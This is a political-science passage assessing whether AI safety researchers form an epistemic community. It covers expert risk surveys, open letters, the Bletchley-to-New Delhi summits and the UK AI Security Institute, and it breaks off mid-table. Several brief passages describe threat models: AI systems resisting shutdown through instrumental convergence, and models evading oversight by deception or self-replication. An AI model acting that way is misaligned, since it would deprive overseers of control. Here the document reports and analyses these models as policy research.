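AI researchers agree on less than atmospheric scientists did when governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol. Large majorities think catastrophic risk deserves attention, but their estimates of its probability range from zero to near certainty, and they have no accepted way to determine which estimates are right.

### A sentence that many people could sign

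The extinction-risk statement of 30 May 2023 reads in full: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the most prominent signatories. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists; Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI; and several professors from Chinese universities. No leader of Meta had signed, but the heads of three other leading AI companies had: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

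The organisers mainly wanted to make the subject respectable. They wrote in the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people found it hard to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks. In their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, they hoped to bring the topic further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas people can discuss without embarrassment. They largely succeeded, since governments were discussing catastrophic AI risk within months.

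But the statement omits nearly everything Haas would want to know: how AI could kill everyone, how likely that is, and what anyone should do about it. One signatory might put the chance at one in a thousand, fear engineered viruses and want more research grants, while another might put it at one in two, fear machines that escape control and want a ban. This lack of detail helps explain why so many people could sign. Molina and Rowland, by contrast, named a gas and a chemical reaction, which other chemists could check.

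The statement is therefore evidence only on Haas's first criterion, principled beliefs, and fairly weak evidence even there, because almost everyone wants humanity to survive. Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues found more distinctive values among the people who built the field. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), they trace its founding ideas to the study of existential risk, to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and to longtermism (the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now). They examined four settings in which the community forms and produces its claims: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Its members then take jobs across technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives them a continuing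 say in debates about AI.

This looks like the kind of network Haas described. However, Ahmed and her colleagues use "epistemic community" to mean a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, which is only part of his definition. They did not set out to test whether members agree on causes or want the same policy. Also, several of the best-known signatories, including Hinton and Bengio, came to the subject from machine learning research rather than through effective altruism.

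### Agreement on attention, disagreement on odds

The usual explanation of AI risk starts with how companies make AI. Engineers train a model on examples and rewards instead of writing its rules by hand, so the model may pursue a goal they did not intend. A capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to acquire resources and to avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. Safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. Other experts worry more about people who would use AI to build weapons, or about companies and states that neglect safety while competing to develop AI.

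Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed the wider AI profession in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In autumn 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. One group of respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16%. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance.

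The same researchers agreed much more on whether the problem deserves work. Seventy per cent thought society should give AI safety research more priority than it did. People can agree on this while disagreeing about the odds, since a person who puts the risk at 1% and another who puts it at 30% can both think that too few people are studying it. The researchers were still divided on the speed of AI progress. Thirty-five per cent would have felt most optimistic with slower progress over the next five years, 27% with the current pace and 38% with faster progress.

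Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind this spread. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had written machine learning papers, and 111 replied, about 10%. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both.

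Field found that the answers clustered into two outlooks. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own and that someone can always turn them off. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect future systems to develop drives towards self-preservation. The split partly follows occupation. Safety researchers' agreement that the risks are overstated averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Only about one respondent in ten was a safety researcher, and most of those came from the fellowship that Field belonged to, so their average may not represent safety researchers in general. The disagreement is about how AI systems will behave, which is what Haas meant by a causal belief.

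Support among AI researchers for slowing AI development may have grown since 2023. In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, compared with the 35% who preferred slower progress in 2023. The figures show a real shift only if the surveys asked similar people similar questions, and "slowing or stopping" is a broader option than "slower".

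AI researchers can look almost unconcerned about existential risk when a survey asks a different question. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked respondents in mid-2024 to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk, and another 4% concerned alignment and control. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). They analysed 4,260 responses, from about 4% of the people they invited. The 7.6% response rate they report counts everyone who started the survey. Their result is compatible with that of Grace and colleagues, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may well worry more about fraud and fake news, which are already happening.

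Two newer panels asked narrower questions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and can revise them after reading one another's reasons. Their 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks to have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations carried on as usual. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts from May and June 2026 by its standing panel of AI experts. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the institute had earlier brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. All the participants who were concerned about AI were specialists, while the sceptics were mainly "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate prediction.

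| Survey | Outcome in question | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of human power, with no time limit | Median 5% |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable social harm by 2030, from AI with dangerous capabilities | Mean 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, at some point before 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
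| Forecasting Research Institute, adversarial collaboration | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 20% among the concerned, 0.12% among the sceptics |

The figures in the table are estimates for different events, and the largest does not come from the most pessimistic group. Saeri's panel would count a cyberattack that cost $100 billion as a catastrophe, though it would be far less severe than extinction. People who quote the figures side by side as estimates of "AI risk" are mixing up these events.

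Famous individuals differ even more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects estimates from 0% for Yann LeCun, through about 50% for Hinton, to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, who have both long written about the danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) bases its case for halting the race on a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI is a significant threat. Experts nearly agree that the threat deserves study, but the surveys do not show a consensus on how large it is.

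### The case against the alarm

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Hinton and Bengio, so ignorance of the technology cannot explain his dissent. He has long argued that language models lack the grasp of the physical world and the ability to plan that a dangerous machine would need, and that making them bigger will not supply either. He also denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate, arguing that humans have that wish because of how they evolved and that engineers can give machines other objectives. In his view, AI will become safe as jet engines did, through building, testing and repair. Other researchers shared his doubts about scaling. O’Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of a leading AI association, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly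 AI that matches people across most tasks.

Safety researchers reply that the danger needs no evolved lust for power, because even a system with ordinary goals would have a reason to resist being switched off, an idea known as instrumental convergence. They add that engineers can learn from a jet crash because it leaves other engineers alive to study it. Past forecasts also count somewhat against anyone who expected slow progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares predictions from 2022 with later results. Specialists gave a 21% chance, and superforecasters 9%, that language models would reach the score they later achieved on MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving. But faster progress refutes only half of LeCun's argument, because a model can become very capable without becoming uncontrollable.

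Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, accept that AI may transform society but reject the alarm about it. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity. Inventors may improve a method quickly, but firms and public services take decades to reorganise around it, especially where mistakes are dangerous. That leaves time for familiar controls such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access. They also think some proposed safety measures would do harm. If governments confined powerful AI to a few trusted developers, they would concentrate power and leave everyone else less able to cope when a safeguard failed. They would rather make society resilient to a wide range of failures.

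Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow adoption may hold for hospitals but not for AI companies, which might adopt AI at once, above all for AI research. In that case, slow diffusion through the rest of the economy would not hold back the systems that worry safety researchers most. Familiar controls also work only if companies use them. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues consulted rated competition between developers as severe a risk as dangerous capabilities, because a race encourages firms to release unsafe systems. Across the literature as a whole, I think Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice holds up better than their forecast, since few safety researchers object to resilience.

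AI ethics researchers criticize the alarm on different grounds. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a pause. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors replied that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and ignored the harm companies were already doing to people. They listed the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, and the concentration of power in a few hands. In their causal account, harm comes from the conduct of firms, and the remedy is to make those firms transparent and accountable. O'Donovan and colleagues likewise want policymakers to address risks that already concern the public before speculative ones.

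Safety researchers answer that governments can address both immediate harms and the risk of extinction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for action on "immediate AI risks" in the same press release that warned of extinction. Many researchers worry about both, and 86% of those surveyed by Grace and colleagues saw false information, such as deepfakes, as a substantial or extreme concern. But ministers and parliaments have limited time, so the complaint about priorities has some merit. For Haas's theory, the ethics researchers matter mostly as a competing network with its own causal beliefs, though the two camps can still back the same measure for different reasons.

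Safety researchers can form an epistemic community without these dissenters' agreement, because Haas never required a whole profession to agree. It is harder to decide who the relevant experts are. If the term covers only people who already fear catastrophe, they agree by definition, but if it covers everyone who understands the technology, those experts disagree about what is known.

### No accepted test of who is right

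Disagreement would matter less if both sides met Haas's third criterion, which is to accept the same way of resolving it. Ozone scientists, for example, had measurements that others could check.

Surveys cannot serve that purpose for AI. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents different versions of their extinction question. The median answer was 5% for extinction caused by AI advances in general, but 10% for extinction caused by human inability to control AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Respondents probably had no settled estimate and were influenced by the wording. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because he thought the questions assumed an existential-risk perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic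 Risks*.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey against the charge that worried people were more likely to answer it. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it also suggests that the 5% depends little on expertise.

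Forecasting offers a stricter test because predictions can be checked against what happens. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduces a panel of 339 experts who make precise predictions every month about AI's abilities and effects. Narayanan co-wrote the paper, so at least one prominent sceptic accepts this method. But accuracy on near-term questions may be a poor guide to accuracy about the end of the century. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Their scores therefore give no reason to prefer either group's view of the long-term risk.

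In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, concerned and sceptical participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best questions they found was expected to close only about one percentage point of the roughly twenty-point gap between the two groups. Both groups could therefore watch the same events until 2030 and still disagree almost as much as before.

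A related weakness of safety research is that its papers seldom cite independent checks of their results. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that a safety researcher has to show that something will not happen, even when a system might behave well only because someone is testing it. Such claims need outside checks more than most. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, audit or outside attempt to break its central result. The sample is small and was coded by one person, but the statistical upper bound on the share of papers citing such a check is 28%, which makes the practice uncommon at best.

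### What the experts asked governments to do

Haas's fourth criterion is a common policy enterprise. The experts' main public appeals differ in what they demand and of whom.

| Appeal | Demand | Addressed to | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | AI laboratories, with a government moratorium if they refused | Laboratories did not pause |
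| Extinction-risk statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk as a global priority | Nobody in particular | No measure to carry out |
| Red-lines call, September 2025 | Agree internationally on what AI must never do or be used for, with enforcement, by the end of 2026 | Governments | No such agreement |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support | Nobody in particular, though only governments could enforce it | No such prohibition |

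The red-lines deadline is less than four weeks away, and governments will almost certainly miss it. The signatories gave examples of possible red lines but left the choice to governments, which made the call easier to sign but gave diplomats less to negotiate over. By comparison, the American proposal before the Montreal Protocol specified the gases and a cut of 95%.

The appeals have become more ambitious, from a six-month pause by companies to binding limits set by states. Bengio signed all four, and Hinton signed every one except the pause letter, so a core of scientists has pushed in a consistent direction, but they have not yet agreed on a programme. A temporary pause, a list of forbidden uses and an open-ended ban on superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at practically every mental task) would each need different rules, inspectors and penalties. The superintelligence statement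 also makes scientific consensus a condition for lifting the ban, but without a shared test of safety, nobody could say when scientists had reached that consensus.

Experts agree more readily on who should act. The panel of Saeri and colleagues assigned the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Two thirds of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed thought that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects. These views support regulation in general but no particular law. Experts who give similar estimates of the danger can still reach opposite conclusions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes estimates of the chance of catastrophe from Bengio (20%) and Amodei (10–25%). Bengio has called for a prohibition, while Amodei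 runs a company that builds some of the most advanced AI systems.

### Companies, funders and the charge of self-interest

Amodei's signature raises a common objection, that the warnings serve the industry. A company that describes its product as powerful enough to end the world is also advertising it, and costly safety rules may hurt small rivals more than large firms. Executives from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the extinction-risk statement, whereas none of the fourteen people in Haas's ozone community worked for DuPont or ICI.

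The executives' choices about what to sign support part of the objection. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the statement that placed no demands on their companies, but none of them signed the pause letter or the superintelligence statement, which would have stopped work their companies were doing. Elon Musk signed the pause letter, then launched his own AI company, xAI, about four months later. For Haas, such conduct indicates an economic interest, whatever the executives sincerely believe about the danger.

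The charge does not apply to everyone who works for an AI company. Haas allowed experts to work for an organisation with a stake in the issue as long as the community's beliefs guided their advice, and some have spoken out even when it hurt them or their employers. Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the risks. In September 2026, leading AI scientists backed an Anthropic researcher's warning of human extinction (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

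Shared funders can also make the field look more united than informed opinion is. If a few like-minded donors pay for most of the jobs, people who doubt the danger will seldom apply for them or get them. Ahmed and her colleagues describe how Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund put large sums into the field in 2022, before his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt. Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, has supported both the Center for AI Safety and AI Impacts. AI Impacts replies that money for its survey has been easy to find, which leaves little reason to please any donor, and that much of it went to respondents to raise the response rate. The answers of people who had hardly thought about the subject also suggest that donors did not produce the 5% median, though donors may well have influenced which causal stories received years of detailed work.

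Haas distinguishes an epistemic community from an interest group by whether its members share causal beliefs that rest on accepted knowledge. Funding alone does not make experts an interest group, since NASA paid the ozone scientists and they were not one. The signatories of the extinction-risk statement, taken together, fit none of the groups in his table, not even an interest group, because they share a value but dispute the causes and want different policies. The company leaders who signed form an interest group, while the academic and nonprofit researchers come closer to an epistemic community.

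### Verdict on the four criteria

| Criterion | Safety researchers | AI researchers in general |
|---|---|---|
| Principled beliefs | Met: preventing catastrophe is their reason for doing the work | Met only as a general wish to avoid disaster |
| Causal beliefs | Mostly met on how control could fail, not on how likely it is | Not met: they are divided over whether AI will act as a tool or an agent |
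| Tests of validity | Not met: independent checks are rare and no agreed evidence would settle the main question | Not met |
| Policy enterprise | Partly met: many want binding limits on the most advanced AI, without agreeing which | Not met in 2023; support for slowing down appears to have grown by 2026 |

On Dunlop's strict reading of Haas, safety researchers would not qualify as an epistemic community based on the third row alone, because a community must be able to settle a serious challenge by its own tests. A looser reading would treat them as a small community still forming inside a divided profession. The theory then predicts that they can put the danger on the agenda, since that only requires agreement that it deserves attention. It gives much less reason to expect a treaty, because governments would first want to know how large the danger is and which restrictions would reduce it.

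## How the warnings reached summits and new government institutes

In March 2023 the British government planned not to intervene in the development of AI. By November it had hosted the first international summit on AI safety and founded the first state institute for testing advanced models. Few governments have changed course on AI so quickly, and the change can be traced almost month by month. The experts' warnings heavily influenced the summit's agenda. But the heads of AI companies took those warnings to Downing Street, and Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, had his own reasons for wanting a summit.

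### What ministers wanted before the warnings

In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) trace British AI policy from its beginnings. They wrote it for the Centre for the Governance of AI, whose researchers took part in the debates it describes, so it is partly an insider's account.

In a white paper in March 2023, Sunak's ministers said they would regulate "the use of AI rather than the technology itself". They thought it premature to make rules for the large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and hoped that light regulation would bring growth after Brexit. They also put £100 million into a taskforce meant to give Britain its own AI models. The New Statesman (2023) pointed out that when they announced the taskforce in April, they stressed economic growth more than safety.

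British politicians had heard warnings of AI catastrophe for years before ChatGPT, but had made little policy in response. The physicist Stephen Hawking said in 2014 that full AI could end the human race. A House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines in 2018 and concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane". A year later Boris Johnson, then prime minister, asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would bring "pink-eyed terminators". Officials added a section on catastrophic risks to the end of their 2021 AI strategy, but it only proposed further work. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave ministers a reason to listen, and it is the main alternative to the experts' influence as an explanation for what came next.

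### From the letters to the summit

The pause letter of March 2023 had several British signatories, including Stuart Russell and the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth. It reached Parliament quickly. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, cited it when he argued that companies should have to show their systems are safe. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones predicted that the government's approach would amount to "toothless exhortation". Ministers did not adopt the pause or create the new regulators that the letter called for.

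On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Their joint statement, in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), says they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak surprised his guests by raising the risks himself. Two people who knew about the meeting told the magazine that he asked why the three had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

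This account does not fit the dates. The Center for AI Safety published the extinction-risk statement on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have heard about it in advance, since the signatories must have seen the text, or the two sources may have merged separate conversations. Either way, the subject had reached No 10 before the statement came out, so the published statement cannot have put extinction on the agenda for 24 May.

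The statement's influence is easier to see in June, when Sunak visited Washington. According to City A.M.'s *Sunak in DC*, he told Sky News that the "creators themselves have talked about risks" on the scale of nuclear war and pandemics, and he gave this as his reason for bringing the companies together. He had met the three company heads before the statement came out, so he was partly justifying something he had already done. By "creators" he may have meant only the company heads, or also scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton. His wording suggests the warning impressed him because it came from people who build AI.

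Accounts conflict over who first proposed the summit. Ritchie and colleagues report that the three company heads urged Sunak to lead one. In TIME's version, Sunak invited them to a summit that his government was already planning. In 2018, the Lords committee had suggested a global summit in London on the ethics of AI. None of these accounts credits the idea to a scientist outside the companies.

Officials had several reasons to like the idea of a summit. The New Statesman described a strategy in which light regulation and public investment would attract the European headquarters of AI companies, while the summit would establish Britain as a world leader on AI regulation. Sunak, who had taken office after two prime ministers fell in one year, would also benefit from an achievement of his own. The Group of Seven (G7) was already discussing AI safety, and the joint statement of 24 May had called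 Britain "well placed to lead the international discussion".

Without the experts, Sunak would probably still have sought some international role on AI, but the obvious subjects for a British meeting would have been ethics, technical standards and growth, as in most of the government's earlier papers. The influence of the experts and company heads explains the summit's focus on catastrophic risk better than it explains why a summit was held. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as "in a state of panic" when Sunak announced the summit in June, just after the extinction-risk statement.

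The taskforce is better evidence of the experts' influence. Ministers had set it up to build British models. Within about two months, in June, Sunak turned it towards safety research with the same money and appointed Hogarth to lead it. Hogarth had signed the pause letter and had written, about the pursuit of human-level AI, "We are not powerless to slow down this race". ChatGPT alone does not explain the change, because ministers already knew about ChatGPT when they set up the taskforce.

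### Advisers with a foot in the industry

On 10 August Sunak chose Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur, and Jonathan Black, a former senior diplomat, to lead the preparations, according to Reuters' *Britain appoints tech expert and diplomat to spearhead AI summit* (2023). The law firm Akin Gump noted the same day, in *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023), that the summit still had no date, guest list or agreed result. That left much for advisers to help decide, and Mai'a Cross would expect experts to have the most effect at such a stage.

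Clifford had helped design the taskforce that spring and was on first-name terms with the leaders of the main AI companies, according to TIME. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a dossier by the campaign group The Citizens, examines these ties. Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, had raised £130 million the year before from investors including Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders. So one of the company heads who, on one account, had urged Sunak to hold a summit had also invested in the summit organiser's firm. This does not show that Clifford did what his investors wanted. Philanthropic money played a less direct part, through Open Philanthropy's support for the Center for AI Safety.

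After the 2024 election, the new Labour government asked Clifford to write its plan for spreading the use of AI. Governments of both parties apparently valued Clifford's ability to get things done with the industry, regardless of Clifford's views on extinction. In Haas's terms, Clifford looks more like a broker than a member of an epistemic community.

Researchers also supplied the summit's organising concept, "frontier AI". They argued in 2023 that governments could write rules for the few models that need the most computing power to train and leave all other developers alone. Ministers renamed their body the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the governments at Bletchley said that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft liked the term too, and founded a Frontier Model Forum. Critics objected that the approach would centralise power and focus attention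 on speculative risks. The concept probably succeeded because ministers could use it to take the danger seriously while promising most firms that nothing would change for them.

Politicians decided to invite China. Some Conservatives objected, but Sunak's team thought that an agreement without China would mean much less. In a speech a week before the summit, Sunak said that AI companies should not be left "marking their own homework", and then that Britain would "not rush to regulate". He now wanted access to the companies' models, but he still did not want a law. In February 2024 his government went slightly further and predicted that all countries would eventually want mandatory rules for the most capable systems.

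### What governments signed

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The Carnegie Endowment said its results included a commitment by governments and leading companies to test advanced models before release, a British safety institute, and support for regular assessments by scientists. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, reported that the testing deal had few details. Ministers told the UK Parliament that Yoshua Bengio would lead the first scientific assessment, which became the International AI Safety Report.

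The later summits make it possible to follow the official wording over more than two years.

| Text | Gravest risk named | Countries | Which of the US, UK and China signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 and the EU | All three |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | "Severe risks", including models that evade human oversight | 27 and the EU | US and UK |
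| Paris, February 2025 | None among the reported priorities | 58 | China |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | None | 87 and the EU | All three |

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories accepted much of the experts' explanation of the danger. They agreed that substantial risks could come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and that nobody fully understands what the most advanced models can do. They singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. But they wrote of "catastrophic harm" instead of "extinction" and dropped the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. They also endorsed a "pro-innovation" approach and promised to act only "as appropriate".

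Safety advocates noticed the softening and were fairly content. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* graded the wording "maybe B+". The commenter noted that it did not mention an AI takeover or everyone dying, and hoped that treaties "with teeth" would follow.

Ministers at Seoul came closer to the experts' causal claims but used a milder adjective. They recognised, in a statement reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), that a model might escape oversight through deception or through "autonomous replication and adaptation", which means copying itself and adjusting to new conditions without permission. The phrase comes from the small field that tests for such abilities, and diplomats are unlikely to have thought of it themselves. The ministers also said they would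 work with companies and scientists to identify thresholds at which a model's risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

The leaders of ten countries and the EU issued a separate, vaguer declaration at Seoul. They placed safety beside innovation and inclusivity and did not mention severe risks. Governments therefore adopted the experts' language more fully in the more technical document, which was agreed at a lower political level, as Cross's conditions would predict. China signed neither text, though the Chinese company Zhipu AI joined Western developers in voluntary safety commitments.

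The subject changed at the Paris summit, where signatories called for AI that is open, inclusive and ethical, warned against market concentration and backed an observatory for AI's energy use, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The United States and Britain, which had the first safety institutes, did not sign.

A year later in New Delhi, all the major powers signed the summit declaration, but it no longer included the experts' warning. The full text, published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), contains neither the word "risk" nor the word "safety". Its endorsers recognised the importance of security and "industry-led voluntary measures", but most of the text is about access, skills, energy and growth. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete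 commitments in it.

The number of signatory countries tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, but the New Delhi text no longer included the warning about catastrophic risk. The 28 governments need not have changed their minds about the danger, since host countries largely choose the subject of a summit and India chose development. But a government that had come to see catastrophic AI risk as a threat to its own interests would have had reason to insist on at least a sentence about it, and none got one into the text. The Bletchley wording now looks more like a result of Britain's agenda as host than a sign of lasting change in how governments see their interests.

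### Scientists inside the state

Haas expected experts' influence to last when they take posts in government, and Britain's AI Safety Institute is a clear example. Sunak created it at the summit by making the taskforce permanent. Its first job was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Hogarth became its chair, and it hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its £100 million budget was about ten times that of the American institute, which opened at the same time.

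The scientists enabled the state to test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping their developers' control. Until then, only the companies, which also wanted to sell the models, could run such tests. Ministers worried only about bias or jobs would have had little reason to pay for them, so the safety researchers' view of the problem strongly influenced the institute's programme.

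The companies set the limits of this ability. Sunak had announced in June 2023 that they would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models, but his staff did not yet know what that meant. Officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which would let testers examine its inner workings. The companies refused. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model, and other governments would have asked for them too. Officials dropped the request and privately admitted that they should not have made it.

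The institute and the companies agreed that testers would access the models through the companies' own computers. The companies agreed not to log the tests, because a developer who could watch them might learn to hide a model's unsafe behaviour. The testers kept classified information out of their questions. They could ask about a harmless virus, since a model that can plan advanced experiments on it can also plan them on a dangerous one. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the science behind these tests could reveal dangers but was too weak to rule them out, so the institute cannot certify that a model is safe.

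The institute also has no power to compel companies, so it depends on their goodwill. At the start of 2025, outsiders could hardly judge whether its tests changed anything, since it often kept the results private. The evidence has improved since then. According to CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*, the institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. When Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release, the institute was the only body outside the United States to receive access for testing. It published a warning about the model's hacking ability within a week.

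### New names and new governments

The institute has also survived changes of government. After winning the July 2024 election, Labour dismissed Nitarshan Rajkumar, a co-founder of the institute, as a senior policy adviser. AEI's *The UK's AI Policy Pivot* reports that Labour also cancelled £1.3 billion of planned AI investment, most of it for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. In February 2025, days after Britain declined to sign in Paris, ministers renamed the body the AI Security Institute. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reports that they signed a deal with Anthropic at the same time to improve public services. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, amid the wider change in US policy.

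The new British name suggests that ministers wanted to talk more about hackers and weapons than about machines beyond human control. It is a weaker guide to the testers' daily work, which covered hacking and weapons from the beginning and still does, as the GPT-5 and Mythos tests show.

Researchers from the institute have since moved closer to the centre of power. In September 2026 the government made Jade Leung, the institute's former chief technology officer, a security adviser to an AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Two months later the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote directly to the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which No 10 published. But *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading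 "a delicate path", keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China on ever more powerful systems as demands for regulation grow.

Other states copied the model. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) counts seven more institutes within two years, in the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since founded their own, according to CEPA. This pattern fits Haas's account, in which experts who persuade one government then find colleagues in others. But a state can also found an institute to keep up with its neighbours or to avoid relying on American tests, so the number of institutes is only rough evidence that governments share the experts' fears.

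In 2024 ten of these bodies formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which does not include China. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first joint guidance. The guidance covers how outside evaluators should choose tests, make their results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities.

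Government laboratories that agree on methods could help supply the independent checks that safety research lacks. However, the guidance covers how to measure a model's abilities but not what a government should do when it finds a dangerous ability. The Seoul ministers had wanted thresholds for that purpose, but the governments at New Delhi did not agree on any.

### What an earlier test of the theory got right

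Three years before the Bletchley summit, *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) applied epistemic community theory to people working in and around AI. It reviewed their campaigns from 2013 to 2019 on autonomous weapons, on ethics and safety, and inside technology companies. In one of the company campaigns, some 3,000 Google employees opposed a Pentagon contract, which Google then declined to renew. Belfield grouped Cross's conditions for success under five headings and found all five broadly favourable.

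| Condition | Belfield's finding in 2020 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| The issue is uncertain and salient | Met | Met far more strongly after ChatGPT |
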